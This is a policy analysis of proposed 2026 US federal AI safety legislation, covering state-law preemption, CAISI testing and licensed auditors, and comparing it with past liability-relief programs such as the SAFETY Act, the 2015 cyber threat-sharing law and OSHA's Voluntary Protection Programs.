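Breaches are hard to handle when relief is conditional. Suppose a company hides a dangerous test result for six months while it is protected from state law. If it loses protection only from the day officials find out, it has gained six months of immunity by cheating. If Congress removes the protection retroactively, states can punish the earlier conduct, but honest companies cannot be sure their protection will last.

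The government might also fail to keep its side of the bargain. A statute would protect companies against this much better than the June 2026 order, which gives them no right to sue. A company sued under a preempted state law could raise preemption as a defense, and a judge would have to apply it whatever the White House thought of the company.

### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued that policy for such a transformative technology would last only if both parties wrote it. The 269-page draft covers much besides safety, including teacher training, layoffs and data center cooling.

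The draft's main duties would fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or destroying more than $1 billion in property. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* also lists a duty to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

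Each large developer would also have to hire a private auditor, called an independent verification organization, to check whether the company follows its plan and whether the plan is good enough. CAISI would license the auditors and could revoke their licenses. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with a current appropriation of $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

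Companies would therefore cooperate mostly with their auditors. CAISI would evaluate frontier systems, but Obernolte's summary lists no duty to give CAISI a model before release. However, large developers would have to give the maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models for security work.

Developers would get the relief automatically. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, even against developers too small to have any of the new federal duties. States would keep their laws on how people use AI and their general laws on matters such as civil rights and product liability. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the confidential audit reports and could sue companies under the federal rules.

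### Training data in the draft

The draft would override AB 2013, California's disclosure law. Trahan's staff said that AB 2013 applies to developers of every size, while the draft would focus reporting on the largest companies and spare start-ups and open-source developers.

That explanation is incomplete. A frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model, but the contents listed in Obernolte's summary are the release date, languages, output types, intended uses, restrictions and risks, not the sources of the training data. A separate pilot program would create a template for documenting models. The template would record the date when a model's training data ends but, as far as the summary shows, not where the data came from. The duty to disclose datasets would thus disappear for large companies as well as small ones. Congress would be giving xAI the relief from disclosure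 that it had failed to win in court, though only for three years.

Copyright and general consumer privacy law would stay as they are. The draft would also direct the White House science office to list federal datasets for release, with priority for data that could support AI training. Companies would not have to do anything in return for either the data or the end of AB 2013.

### How much state law the draft would displace

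Some commentators thought the draft would displace only the three state laws on frontier safety: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Bullock (2026), a researcher at LawAI, would have welcomed that. In *Congress Should Do Something*, he considered it a reasonable compromise to replace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports with stronger federal rules on the same subjects, but he doubted that judges would read the draft so narrowly.

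The draft defines "development" to include setting a model's training objectives, training it, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it is ready for release. Judges interpreting similar federal laws have looked at what a state rule does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which states could not do. By the same logic, courts could strike down a state rule about selling chatbots if a company could comply only by retraining the model.

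Bullock therefore expected the draft to displace AB 2013, Colorado's AI law, some California privacy regulations and parts of a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child abuse material. State laws on chatbots for children might or might not survive. He worried more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when models will be more capable and their risks harder to deny.

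He also found a gap in enforcement. CAISI could penalize a company for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but the draft did not clearly require the company to fix what the auditor found. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought enacting it unchanged would do more harm than good.

Safety groups objected to the same trade. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor for state legislation into a "federal ceiling". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry and labor groups too.

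### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the same project. It sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.
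- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need continuing assessment by a licensed organization, which could see its unredacted records at any time.

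The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a much narrower preemption clause than the one in June. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. AB 2013 would probably survive, because it deals with datasets rather than catastrophic risk and the summary does not mention training data. The summary also gives no expiry date, so the preemption may be permanent.

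The bill goes further than the draft in making companies respond to criticism. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give a developer 14 days after receiving an assessment to tell the assessor how it will make the recommended corrections. The assessor would have seven days to judge whether the plan is enough. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

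The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. Renewal would require a new finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The company could then challenge the order in court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

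This part of the bill responds to the events of June 2026. Under such a law, Anthropic would have received written reasons for Lutnick's directive and could have challenged them at a hearing. A determined secretary might still use export controls by citing some other danger. Even so, a company might reasonably value this protection from improvised federal action more than the preemption clause, which would displace only a few state laws.

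A company that broke the federal rules would keep its relief from state law, so fines are the main penalty. One violation lasting a year could cost $365 million. That is over a fifth of average annual revenue for a company just above the $5 billion threshold, but the richest developers could afford it. Violating an emergency order could cost ten times as much, and a willful violation would be a crime.

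The bill also contains two legal protections of the kind OpenAI had sought. It would exempt assessment reports and supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act, much as OpenAI had requested for data it shared with CAISI. It would also grant immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe, but to the licensed assessors rather than the developers. An injured person could sue an assessor only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would vouch for a frontier model without some such protection. But assessors that cannot easily be sued have less reason to be strict, so the threat of losing their licenses would have to keep them strict.

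### The Senate draft

Senate negotiators were working on a stricter version of the same trade. Rozen (2026) reported on September 11, in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, that they were considering a duty of care that would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

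The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In exchange for the industry accepting these controls, Congress would override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) noted that no bill text had been published, so the scope and length of the preemption are unknown. The reported terms do not include training data.

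A duty of care is more flexible than a list of required documents because it can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when Congress passed the law. It is also vaguer, because a company would learn exactly what "reasonable" meant only when an official or a judge ruled on its conduct. The state rules that the duty replaced would have been at least as clear.

Three senators led the talks: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Klobuchar insisted that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. That would turn the access OpenAI had offered voluntarily into a legal duty. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests.

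On September 16 a coalition wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory standards and independent evaluations. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the groups urged Congress to set minimum standards and let states go further. They opposed giving up "strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". If Congress followed this advice, companies would have new federal duties but get no relief from state law in exchange.

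### The October proposals and Amodei's plan

In October, a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, and on the same day the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework on catastrophic risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). As Law360 summarized them, neither proposal concerns training data. The House draft would increase companies' liability, whereas OpenAI requested limits on liability in 2025.

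Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan for legislation in November 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. None of these measures deals with training data or depends on a company receiving something in return.

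The plan extends government control from deployment to training. In June, Anthropic had proposed testing modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. Control over training would let officials act before a dangerous model exists, but they would have to judge the model from forecasts because there would be no finished version to test.

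### Ball's conditional alternative

Dean Ball, the researcher who had found OpenAI's preemption request confusing, proposed an exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). Developers could choose to be overseen by private bodies that the government would authorize and supervise. A developer that met a body's heightened standard of care would receive a certificate and protection from tort liability for harm that customers caused by misusing its models.

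If a criminal used a certified company's model to write software that shut down a hospital, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer. A developer without a certificate would have to defend itself under ordinary law. The protection would not cover civil rights or consumer protection claims, because Ball designed the system mainly for physical harm and loss of property. If policymakers added algorithmic bias to the standards, he would add a matching protection from civil rights suits.

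Ball's list of safeguards that such a system might encourage includes giving the government models for national security testing before release. His proposal is therefore the closest to OpenAI's 2025 offer, though developers would get protection from lawsuits rather than from state regulation. The list also mentions checking training data, but for security vulnerabilities. The protection would not affect an author suing over the copying of her books, because her complaint is about what the developer did rather than a customer's misuse.

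Several private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball hoped this competition would reveal which methods work, and he included safeguards against a race to the bottom. Such a race is a real risk because developers would choose their own overseers. Bullock similarly expected that, under Illinois's audit law, auditors paid by AI companies would compete to cause their customers the least trouble.

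Companies would join only if they feared lawsuits. If judges rarely held developers responsible for their customers' crimes, a certificate would be worth little. The House Democrats' October draft could make it more valuable by making lawsuits easier. Congress could combine the draft with certification by increasing liability for everyone and then reducing it for developers that pass inspection.

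The proposals that include legal relief compare as follows.

| Proposal | Relief for developers | Must a developer earn it? | Duration | Who judges safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | No state laws aimed at model development | No | Three years | Auditors licensed by CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act | No new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports | No | No end date in the summary | Licensed assessors; the commerce secretary in emergencies |
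| Senate draft | Preemption of state AI laws, scope unknown | Not reported | Not reported | Disputed; courts would hear challenges |
| Ball's proposal | No tort suits over customers' misuse | Yes, by certification | Presumably while certified | Private bodies under government supervision |

### Could state law disappear before federal testing works?

OpenAI had changed its own proposal by June 2, 2026, when it published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law. Two weeks later, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank, reproduced the text with comments under the same title.

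OpenAI's blueprint would replace the voluntary partnership of 2025 with a mandatory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model. Congress would also adopt the state safety laws as the national rule, the strategy Lehane was still pursuing in August, and then preempt state laws on the same risks. OpenAI called this "reverse federalism". It also wrote that companies should not receive blanket protection from liability, a change from its 2025 request. The blueprint's provisions on preemption and testing do not mention training data.

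Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warned that Congress could carry out these steps in a dangerous order. Preemption takes effect as soon as a statute orders it, but testing takes years to build. CAISI would need expert staff, classified computers and agreed methods, and there is no accepted way yet to measure some risks, such as loss of control. The blueprint also relies on qualified AI auditors, a profession that hardly exists. If Congress enacted everything at once, California could no longer enforce SB 53, which is already in force, while the federal government was still hiring staff to run its replacement.

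The deadline rule makes the problem worse. If CAISI had too few staff to finish a test on time, the model would go on sale untested, and this would be most likely when the agency was busiest. Khan suggested giving CAISI a limited extension instead of letting the company proceed. She also thought government staff might do the assessments faster and more independently than a new private industry, because there are only about five frontier developers.

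OpenAI partly anticipates this criticism. It proposes preemption once the federal framework is "in place" and mandatory testing once CAISI has the necessary expertise. But a framework could be enacted long before anyone can operate it, and OpenAI did not say whether "in place" means enacted or operational.

The FRONTIER Act shows how such a gap could arise. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write its main rules, and existing large developers would have a year to publish their safety plans. If preemption began on the day of enactment, states might be unable to enforce similar duties for up to a year before the federal ones applied. Trahan's summary leaves some doubt about whether preemption would cover existing state laws, since it describes a ban on "new" state obligations but names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets.

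Congress could close the gap by delaying preemption until the federal rules were in force and the testers were ready. Someone would have to decide when both conditions were met. A commerce secretary eager to remove state law might certify the system before it was ready, while one who disliked the bargain could withhold certification indefinitely. A court or an independent auditor could check the decision, but that would mean more delay for the companies.

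### The case for a single federal rule

Supporters of one national rule have good answers to parts of this critique. Waiting for perfect federal tests would leave the country relying on state laws, which are also limited. Bullock pointed out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a brief, general safety framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for such documents. It also has far more experience with complicated technical rules than a state agency does.

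Not every federal duty would take years to start. The transparency section of the June draft copies parts of SB 53 almost word for word, and companies already publish the documents it requires. Khan considered transparency the easiest part of OpenAI's blueprint to put into practice. Her warning is much stronger for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, where the methods are missing, than for reports that companies already write.

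The sponsors also argue that the bill would make the rules uniform. A developer sells the same model everywhere, so conflicting state rules could force it to follow the strictest ones or maintain several versions. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road". This is a fair argument for replacing overlapping duties, but the three frontier safety laws are already very similar, so merging them might save little.

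Bullock's best argument for acting soon is that, without a statute, the executive branch will keep dealing with dangerous models case by case, as it did in June. He wanted Congress to start building a competent federal regulator at once and to displace state law one subject at a time. That approach would give companies less immediate relief, but legislators would know what state law they were replacing.

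### Where the bills stand

Congress had not passed any of these proposals by early December 2026. The Great American AI Act remained a discussion draft. The House referred the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of September 9. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) reported on September 29 that Senate negotiators might not introduce a bill before the election. The October proposals were a draft and a framework, and those of Amodei, Ball and OpenAI were recommendations.

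Democrats won both chambers in the November election and take control in January 2027. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will chair the committees and decide which bills get a vote. Cruz will lose the Commerce chair, and Obernolte will need Trahan or another Democrat even more than he did in 2026.

The new majorities make a broad ban on state AI laws less likely, at least without much stronger federal duties in exchange. Democrats still cannot write the law alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump can veto whatever passes. The White House wants preemption, but it has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted in June. Each side can block what the other wants most. A deal would probably pair mandatory testing with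 narrow preemption. Copyright would be hard to add because members of both parties have proposed bills that favor authors over developers.

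## What happened when other industries got legal relief for cooperating?

In March 2025 OpenAI wrote that its offer "would extend the tradition" of companies giving the government knowledge and access in exchange for legal relief, but it named no example. Three federal programs, covering anti-terrorism products, data on cyberattacks, and workplace safety, come close to this exchange and have records long enough to judge. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program provides a contrast, because its members promised better conduct without receiving any statutory relief. None of the four provides good evidence that legal relief by itself changes how companies behave.

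### The SAFETY Act

After September 11, 2001, companies that sold security equipment worried that lawsuits over one missed bomb could bankrupt them. Congress responded in November 2002 with the SAFETY Act, which limits what a seller owes if terrorists strike despite its product. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decides which products, services and software qualify.

DHS offers two levels of protection. For the first, designation, a seller must show that its product works, either in operational tests or through prior use, according to DHS's *Designations*. The seller must also carry liability insurance in an amount DHS sets, and it cannot owe more than that amount after an attack. If DHS required $50 million of insurance and an attack the product should have stopped caused $400 million in damage, the seller and its insurer would pay at most $50 million. The act preserves claims against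 the attackers, but they can seldom pay.

The second level, certification, requires a closer review, in which DHS uses the seller's safety and hazard analyses to determine whether the product will perform as intended, matches its specifications and is safe to use. Courts then presume that the seller has the government contractor defense, which normally protects companies that build equipment to the government's specifications. Under the U.S. Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), a plaintiff can overcome the presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct in what it told DHS during the review, so carelessness after approval does not overcome it.

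The relief can also outlast the designation, which normally runs for five years, because anything a company installs in that period stays protected for as long as it is in use.

DHS approved more than 1,000 products in the program's first 15 years, which HSToday, a homeland security news site, treated as proof of success. The summer 2026 approvals in DHS's *Approved Technologies* include the security program at the Chicago White Sox ballpark, high-security fencing and active shooter drills. The numbers show that companies want the protection, but not whether the products stop attacks or how many would have gone on sale without it.

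The case of an AI weapons scanner shows the limits of DHS's review. Evolv Technology (2022) announced that DHS had designated its Express scanner, which uses AI to detect weapons, and described the department's review as rigorous. The FTC later alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed that the scanner, which was in more than 800 schools, could detect all weapons. In June 2026 DHS designated a second Evolv product, a bag scanner, and SecurityInfoWatch reported that Express was still on the approved list. The two agencies did not necessarily disagree, since DHS had judged the product's use against terrorism and the FTC had judged its advertising. But a school could easily have taken the designation as a general endorsement, and a customer could make the same mistake about an AI model that CAISI had tested.

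The best-known attempt to use the act in court ended without a ruling. On October 1, 2017, a gunman in MGM Resorts' Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired on a concert crowd of 22,000. Less than six months earlier, DHS had certified some services of the concert's security company. MGM invoked the act in suits against hundreds of victims, asking federal courts to declare that it owed them nothing. CBS News reported in 2018 that no court had tested the act.

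MGM's argument depended on the shooting being an act of terrorism, which the statute leaves to the secretary of homeland security to determine. DHS said the secretary had made no such determination, according to Claims Journal (2018). *Practicing SAFETY*, published in the Michigan law journal MTLR, recounts that the parties then went into mediation. MGM later agreed to pay the victims up to $800 million. A company can't easily rely on relief that depends on an official's decision after a disaster, even when the product is already certified.

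### The cybersecurity sharing law of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the closest precedent for exchanging information for legal protection. A company under attack can help others by sharing technical signs of the attack, which the law calls cyber threat indicators. Before the act, companies had reason to fear privacy or antitrust claims if they shared them.

The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) now requires courts to promptly dismiss any suit against a private company for sharing a threat indicator in the way the law allows. Before sharing, the company has to remove personal information not directly related to the threat. It does not have to apply for the protection, which covers only the sharing. If hackers steal customers' data, the customers can still sue the company over the theft, even if it reported the attack.

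Congress did much more to keep the system voluntary than OpenAI proposed to do. Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, the act does not let officials demand information, make a grant or contract depend on sharing indicators, or withhold the government's own indicators from companies that share none. OpenAI, by contrast, wanted easier access to government contracts as a reward for taking part.

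Congress also barred governments from using shared indicators to regulate companies, with some exceptions, according to the law's text on govinfo. AI developers have no similar protection when they give CAISI a model, so a flaw they reveal could become grounds for restricting the model.

The 2015 law contains two things on OpenAI's list. It exempts shared indicators from the Freedom of Information Act, and it preempts state law, but only rules that restrict or expressly regulate the activities it authorizes, such as sharing. States can still enforce their other security and privacy laws against companies that share indicators.

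To carry out the law, DHS built Automated Indicator Sharing, a free system run by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these annual totals for indicators and defensive measures combined.

| Year | Indicators and measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
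| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 268 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The legal protection was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the swings in sharing. Sharing collapsed in 2022 when one federal agency that had shared about 9 million items stopped. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one cybersecurity company, which joined in March and added more than 4 million items to each of two collections. Without that company, the total for 2024 would have been at most about 2.3 million.

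The number of participants fell by 65 percent between 2020 and 2024. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported an earlier finding by the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) inspector general that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping data suppliers. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) also found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the overall quality of the threat information. Protection from lawsuits removed one reason not to share, but companies also needed something useful in return.

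Other official reviews are more favorable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in *Cybersecurity* (2025) that the law had contributed positively to sharing, and noted that companies previously had no readily available way to share threat data. Inspectors general from seven departments and agencies found that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024, though barriers remained, according to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). Agencies and companies also exchange information by email, in reports and in person, so the automated system's totals miss part of what they share. None of these reviews estimates how many attacks the sharing prevented.

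The inspectors general also reported that CISA stopped sharing classified indicators in 2024, after deciding that their successes didn't justify the cost in technology and staff. This bears on OpenAI's request for classified threat intelligence. Classified briefings on weapons may well be worth more to an AI developer than classified indicators were to network operators, but secret information is expensive to share because everyone who handles it needs a clearance and secure equipment.

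Congress has since let the law lapse more than once, first on September 30, 2025. It passed short extensions, then renewed the law retroactively until September 30, 2026, in a spending law signed on February 3, 2026 (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A stopgap measure keeps the protections in place until December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want them to run through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

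A long-term renewal has support from both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for it, has blocked it because he wants to add limits on government contacts with social media companies. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat data, had not seen "too much change" in sharing during the dispute. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations that were not yet sharing. He also wanted Congress to update the definitions to cover AI, including distillation attacks.

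This gives some idea of what AI companies could expect from a preemption clause with an end date, such as the three-year ban in the June 2026 House draft. Companies with established routines might keep following them during a lapse, but renewing even a popular law can depend on one senator's unrelated demand.

### OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has offered a different kind of relief since 1982. Employers with strong safety systems can apply to its Voluntary Protection Programs. OSHA sends a team to examine the site, which normally needs injury rates below its industry's average to reach the top level, called Star. OSHA then drops the site from its routine inspections, but inspectors still come after a death, a serious accident or a worker's formal complaint.

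The exchange makes sense in theory. OSHA has a limited number of inspectors, and it can send them to more dangerous workplaces if it knows which employers keep their workers safe. The relief is also modest, since the employer must still obey every safety rule.

GAO's audit of the program, *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), found that OSHA's controls were not good enough to ensure that only qualified sites took part. The number of sites had roughly doubled in five years, and some stayed in the program after workers had died there. OSHA had also not set goals or measures to show whether the program worked. The Labor Department's inspector general raised similar concerns about unqualified sites in 2013.

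Participants' tendency to have low injury rates is weak evidence that the program works, because low rates are a condition of entry. A fair test would compare similar workplaces that did and did not join. Employers also record their own injuries, and a manager who could lose a Star rating has a reason to leave some out.

### Responsible Care

American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Their trade association required every member to commit to codes of practice on matters such as pollution prevention and plant safety. Congress gave them no legal relief in return. The companies hoped to regain public trust and probably also to discourage new regulation.

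Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the emissions that more than 3,000 chemical plants reported to the federal Toxics Release Inventory for 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared plants with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After joining, members reduced their emissions more slowly than nonmembers did. King and Lenox blamed the lack of explicit sanctions, which let a company benefit from the program's reputation without making the improvements it called for.

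Later research partly confirms this. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger accounted for companies' choice of whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by roughly two thirds.

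The difference may come from who is harmed. An explosion destroys the company's plant and injures its staff, while routine emissions mostly harm people who live nearby. If AI companies behaved similarly, voluntary commitments would work better against dangers that hurt the developer directly, such as the theft of model weights, than against misuse that harms strangers. The companies scored poorly on their 2023 promise to protect weights, but those scores do not settle the question because they measured only disclosure.

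### Which features seem to matter

The four programs differ in the following ways.

| Program | Legal relief | Who checks | What ends the relief | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETY Act | Cap on damages after a terrorist attack; contractor defense if certified | DHS, before approval | For the contractor defense, fraud or willful misconduct in the application | Over 1,000 approvals; effect on security unknown |
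| 2015 sharing law | No lawsuits over sharing | A judge, if someone sues | Sharing in a way the law does not allow | Large swings in volume; fewer participants |
| OSHA's programs | No routine inspections | OSHA, on site | Removal by OSHA, which was sometimes slow to act | Effect on injuries unclear |
| Responsible Care | None | Members at first, outside auditors later | Not applicable | Fewer accidents, but more pollution than at similar plants |

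Outside verification is necessary, but OSHA's experience suggests that it is not enough. The agency inspected sites before admitting them and still kept some that no longer deserved their status. Someone has to check again after a company receives its reward, and withdraw the reward if the company no longer qualifies. An agency that advertises its program's growing membership has a reason not to check closely.

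The sharing law handles violations most neatly. It sets a separate condition for each protected act, so a company that shares data improperly loses protection only for that act. Congress could not easily copy this for preemption, because preemption would cover a developer's whole safety program for years.

Reviews of voluntary programs generally report small benefits. In *Reality Check* (2007), Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer collected case studies of environmental programs in the United States, Europe and Japan, and found typical gains of around 5 percent over what would have happened without the programs. That is a small gain if the government has to give up a major regulation to get it.

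Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examines when companies keep such promises. It covers American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with a poor record were especially unlikely to follow through.

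These findings suggest that steady inspection helps voluntary programs work, while a company under direct threat may make a promise it doesn't intend to keep. That complicates the usual argument that a credible threat of regulation makes such programs work. It is also a reason to doubt how much the government gained from the export-control letter of June 2026, and a reason for Congress to keep some regulator watching the AI developers that take part, including the states if CAISI is not ready.

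### Where the comparison with frontier models fails

The SAFETY Act encourages companies to sell products they might otherwise keep off the market. One criterion for approval is a substantial likelihood that nobody will deploy the technology without the act's liability protection. Frontier developers already sell their models to hundreds of millions of people, so they could hardly claim to meet this criterion. The act also covers only technology made, adapted or bought specifically to counter terrorism. An AI tool that screens bags qualifies, but a general chatbot probably does not, and the government worries that the chatbot might help the attacker.

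CAISI would find it harder than OSHA does to tell a good participant from a bad one. Officials can count workplace injuries and chemical releases every year, but they have no comparable yearly rate of AI-assisted pandemics for identifying and removing developers that are worse than average. CAISI has to judge a model from tests of what it might do, and the methods for those tests are still unsettled.

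CAISI could know five frontier developers far better than OSHA can know thousands of workplaces. But the automated sharing system lost most of its volume when one participant left, and a testing program with so few members would be just as vulnerable to a departure. A company that important can press for easier terms, and officials would be reluctant to expel it.

In the three federal programs, the cooperation and the relief also concern the same activity. DHS reviews a scanner and limits claims over it, and OSHA inspects a workplace and then inspects it less often. OpenAI's narrow request for preemption fits this pattern because both the cooperation and the relief concern security. Trading model access for copyright relief would not, since safety tests do not show how a developer got its data.

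None of the four programs gives a company the right to use other people's property. The SAFETY Act reduces what injured people can recover, so outsiders bear some of its cost, but it deals with deaths, injuries and damage from terrorism and would not affect an author's copyright claim. In the 2015 sharing law, Congress specified that nothing in the act would "abrogate trade secret or intellectual property rights".

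## Who gains and who pays if the exchange goes through?

Creators would lose almost nothing under the exchange OpenAI proposed in 2025, because the state laws it would preempt, on frontier model security, do not protect their work. They would lose more if Congress also preempted disclosure laws such as California's AB 2013, and the most if it declared training to be fair use. OpenAI never offered testing in return for such a declaration, but its argument about China, if correct, would help justify one.

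| Group | Model access for relief from state security laws | The same, plus a law that training is fair use |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Fewer state duties, at the cost of delay and disclosure | Also an end to most claims over training, though not over pirated copies |
| Small developers | Little, unless they can afford to take part | Free training data, but firms built on licenses lose their advantage |
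| Federal government | More knowledge of unreleased models | Perhaps a stronger domestic industry |
| Creators | Almost no effect | Loss of license fees and bargaining power |
| State residents | Less state enforcement on severe risks | No further loss as residents |

### The case for the exchange

The government would mainly gain knowledge of unreleased models, which no statute clearly entitles CAISI to demand. If the promise of relief persuaded one otherwise unwilling developer to take part, officials might learn of a dangerous ability weeks before the model's public release.

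Companies would gain certainty. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who teaches at Washington University in St. Louis, argued in *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) that developers could otherwise face 50 different safety standards, each with its own reports and agency. He also feared that California, where the leading companies are based, could in effect set policy for the whole country.

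Under the China argument, everyone in the United States would also benefit. Lehane wrote in March 2025 that Chinese developers probably already have all the data American companies use, so restricting the American companies would put them at a disadvantage "while gaining little in the way of protections" for creators. This argument is the only part of the case that connects copyright to national security, so a wider exchange depends heavily on it.

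### How close are Chinese models?

Lehane described the American lead as narrow and shrinking, and the evidence from 2026 supports him. In the spring, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. By August, DW described a gap of a few months, down from as much as five years. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

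CAISI's estimate comes from testing one Chinese model, while Epoch AI's compares open models with closed ones regardless of country. Epoch AI's figure is still relevant to China because the leading open models are Chinese.

In October the software developer Simon Willison reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 on an index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Only Claude Opus 5.5 had scored higher, with 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 53. American companies have since released stronger models.

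The lead may be wider in the skills that worry security officials most. In May, Dario Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a rival model, Kimi K3, but it completed a simulated network attack much less often than the best closed models in the joint British and American tests.

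### Would copyright limits lose the race?

Because the American lead is narrow, a setback could be damaging, but that does not show that copyright limits would cause one. American developers kept training on unlicensed works throughout this period, and if Lehane is right, their Chinese rivals had the same data. In that case, something other than data, such as chips, money or engineering skill, must explain why the Americans are months ahead. DW reported that American restrictions on advanced chips had pushed Chinese companies toward cheaper, "good enough" models.

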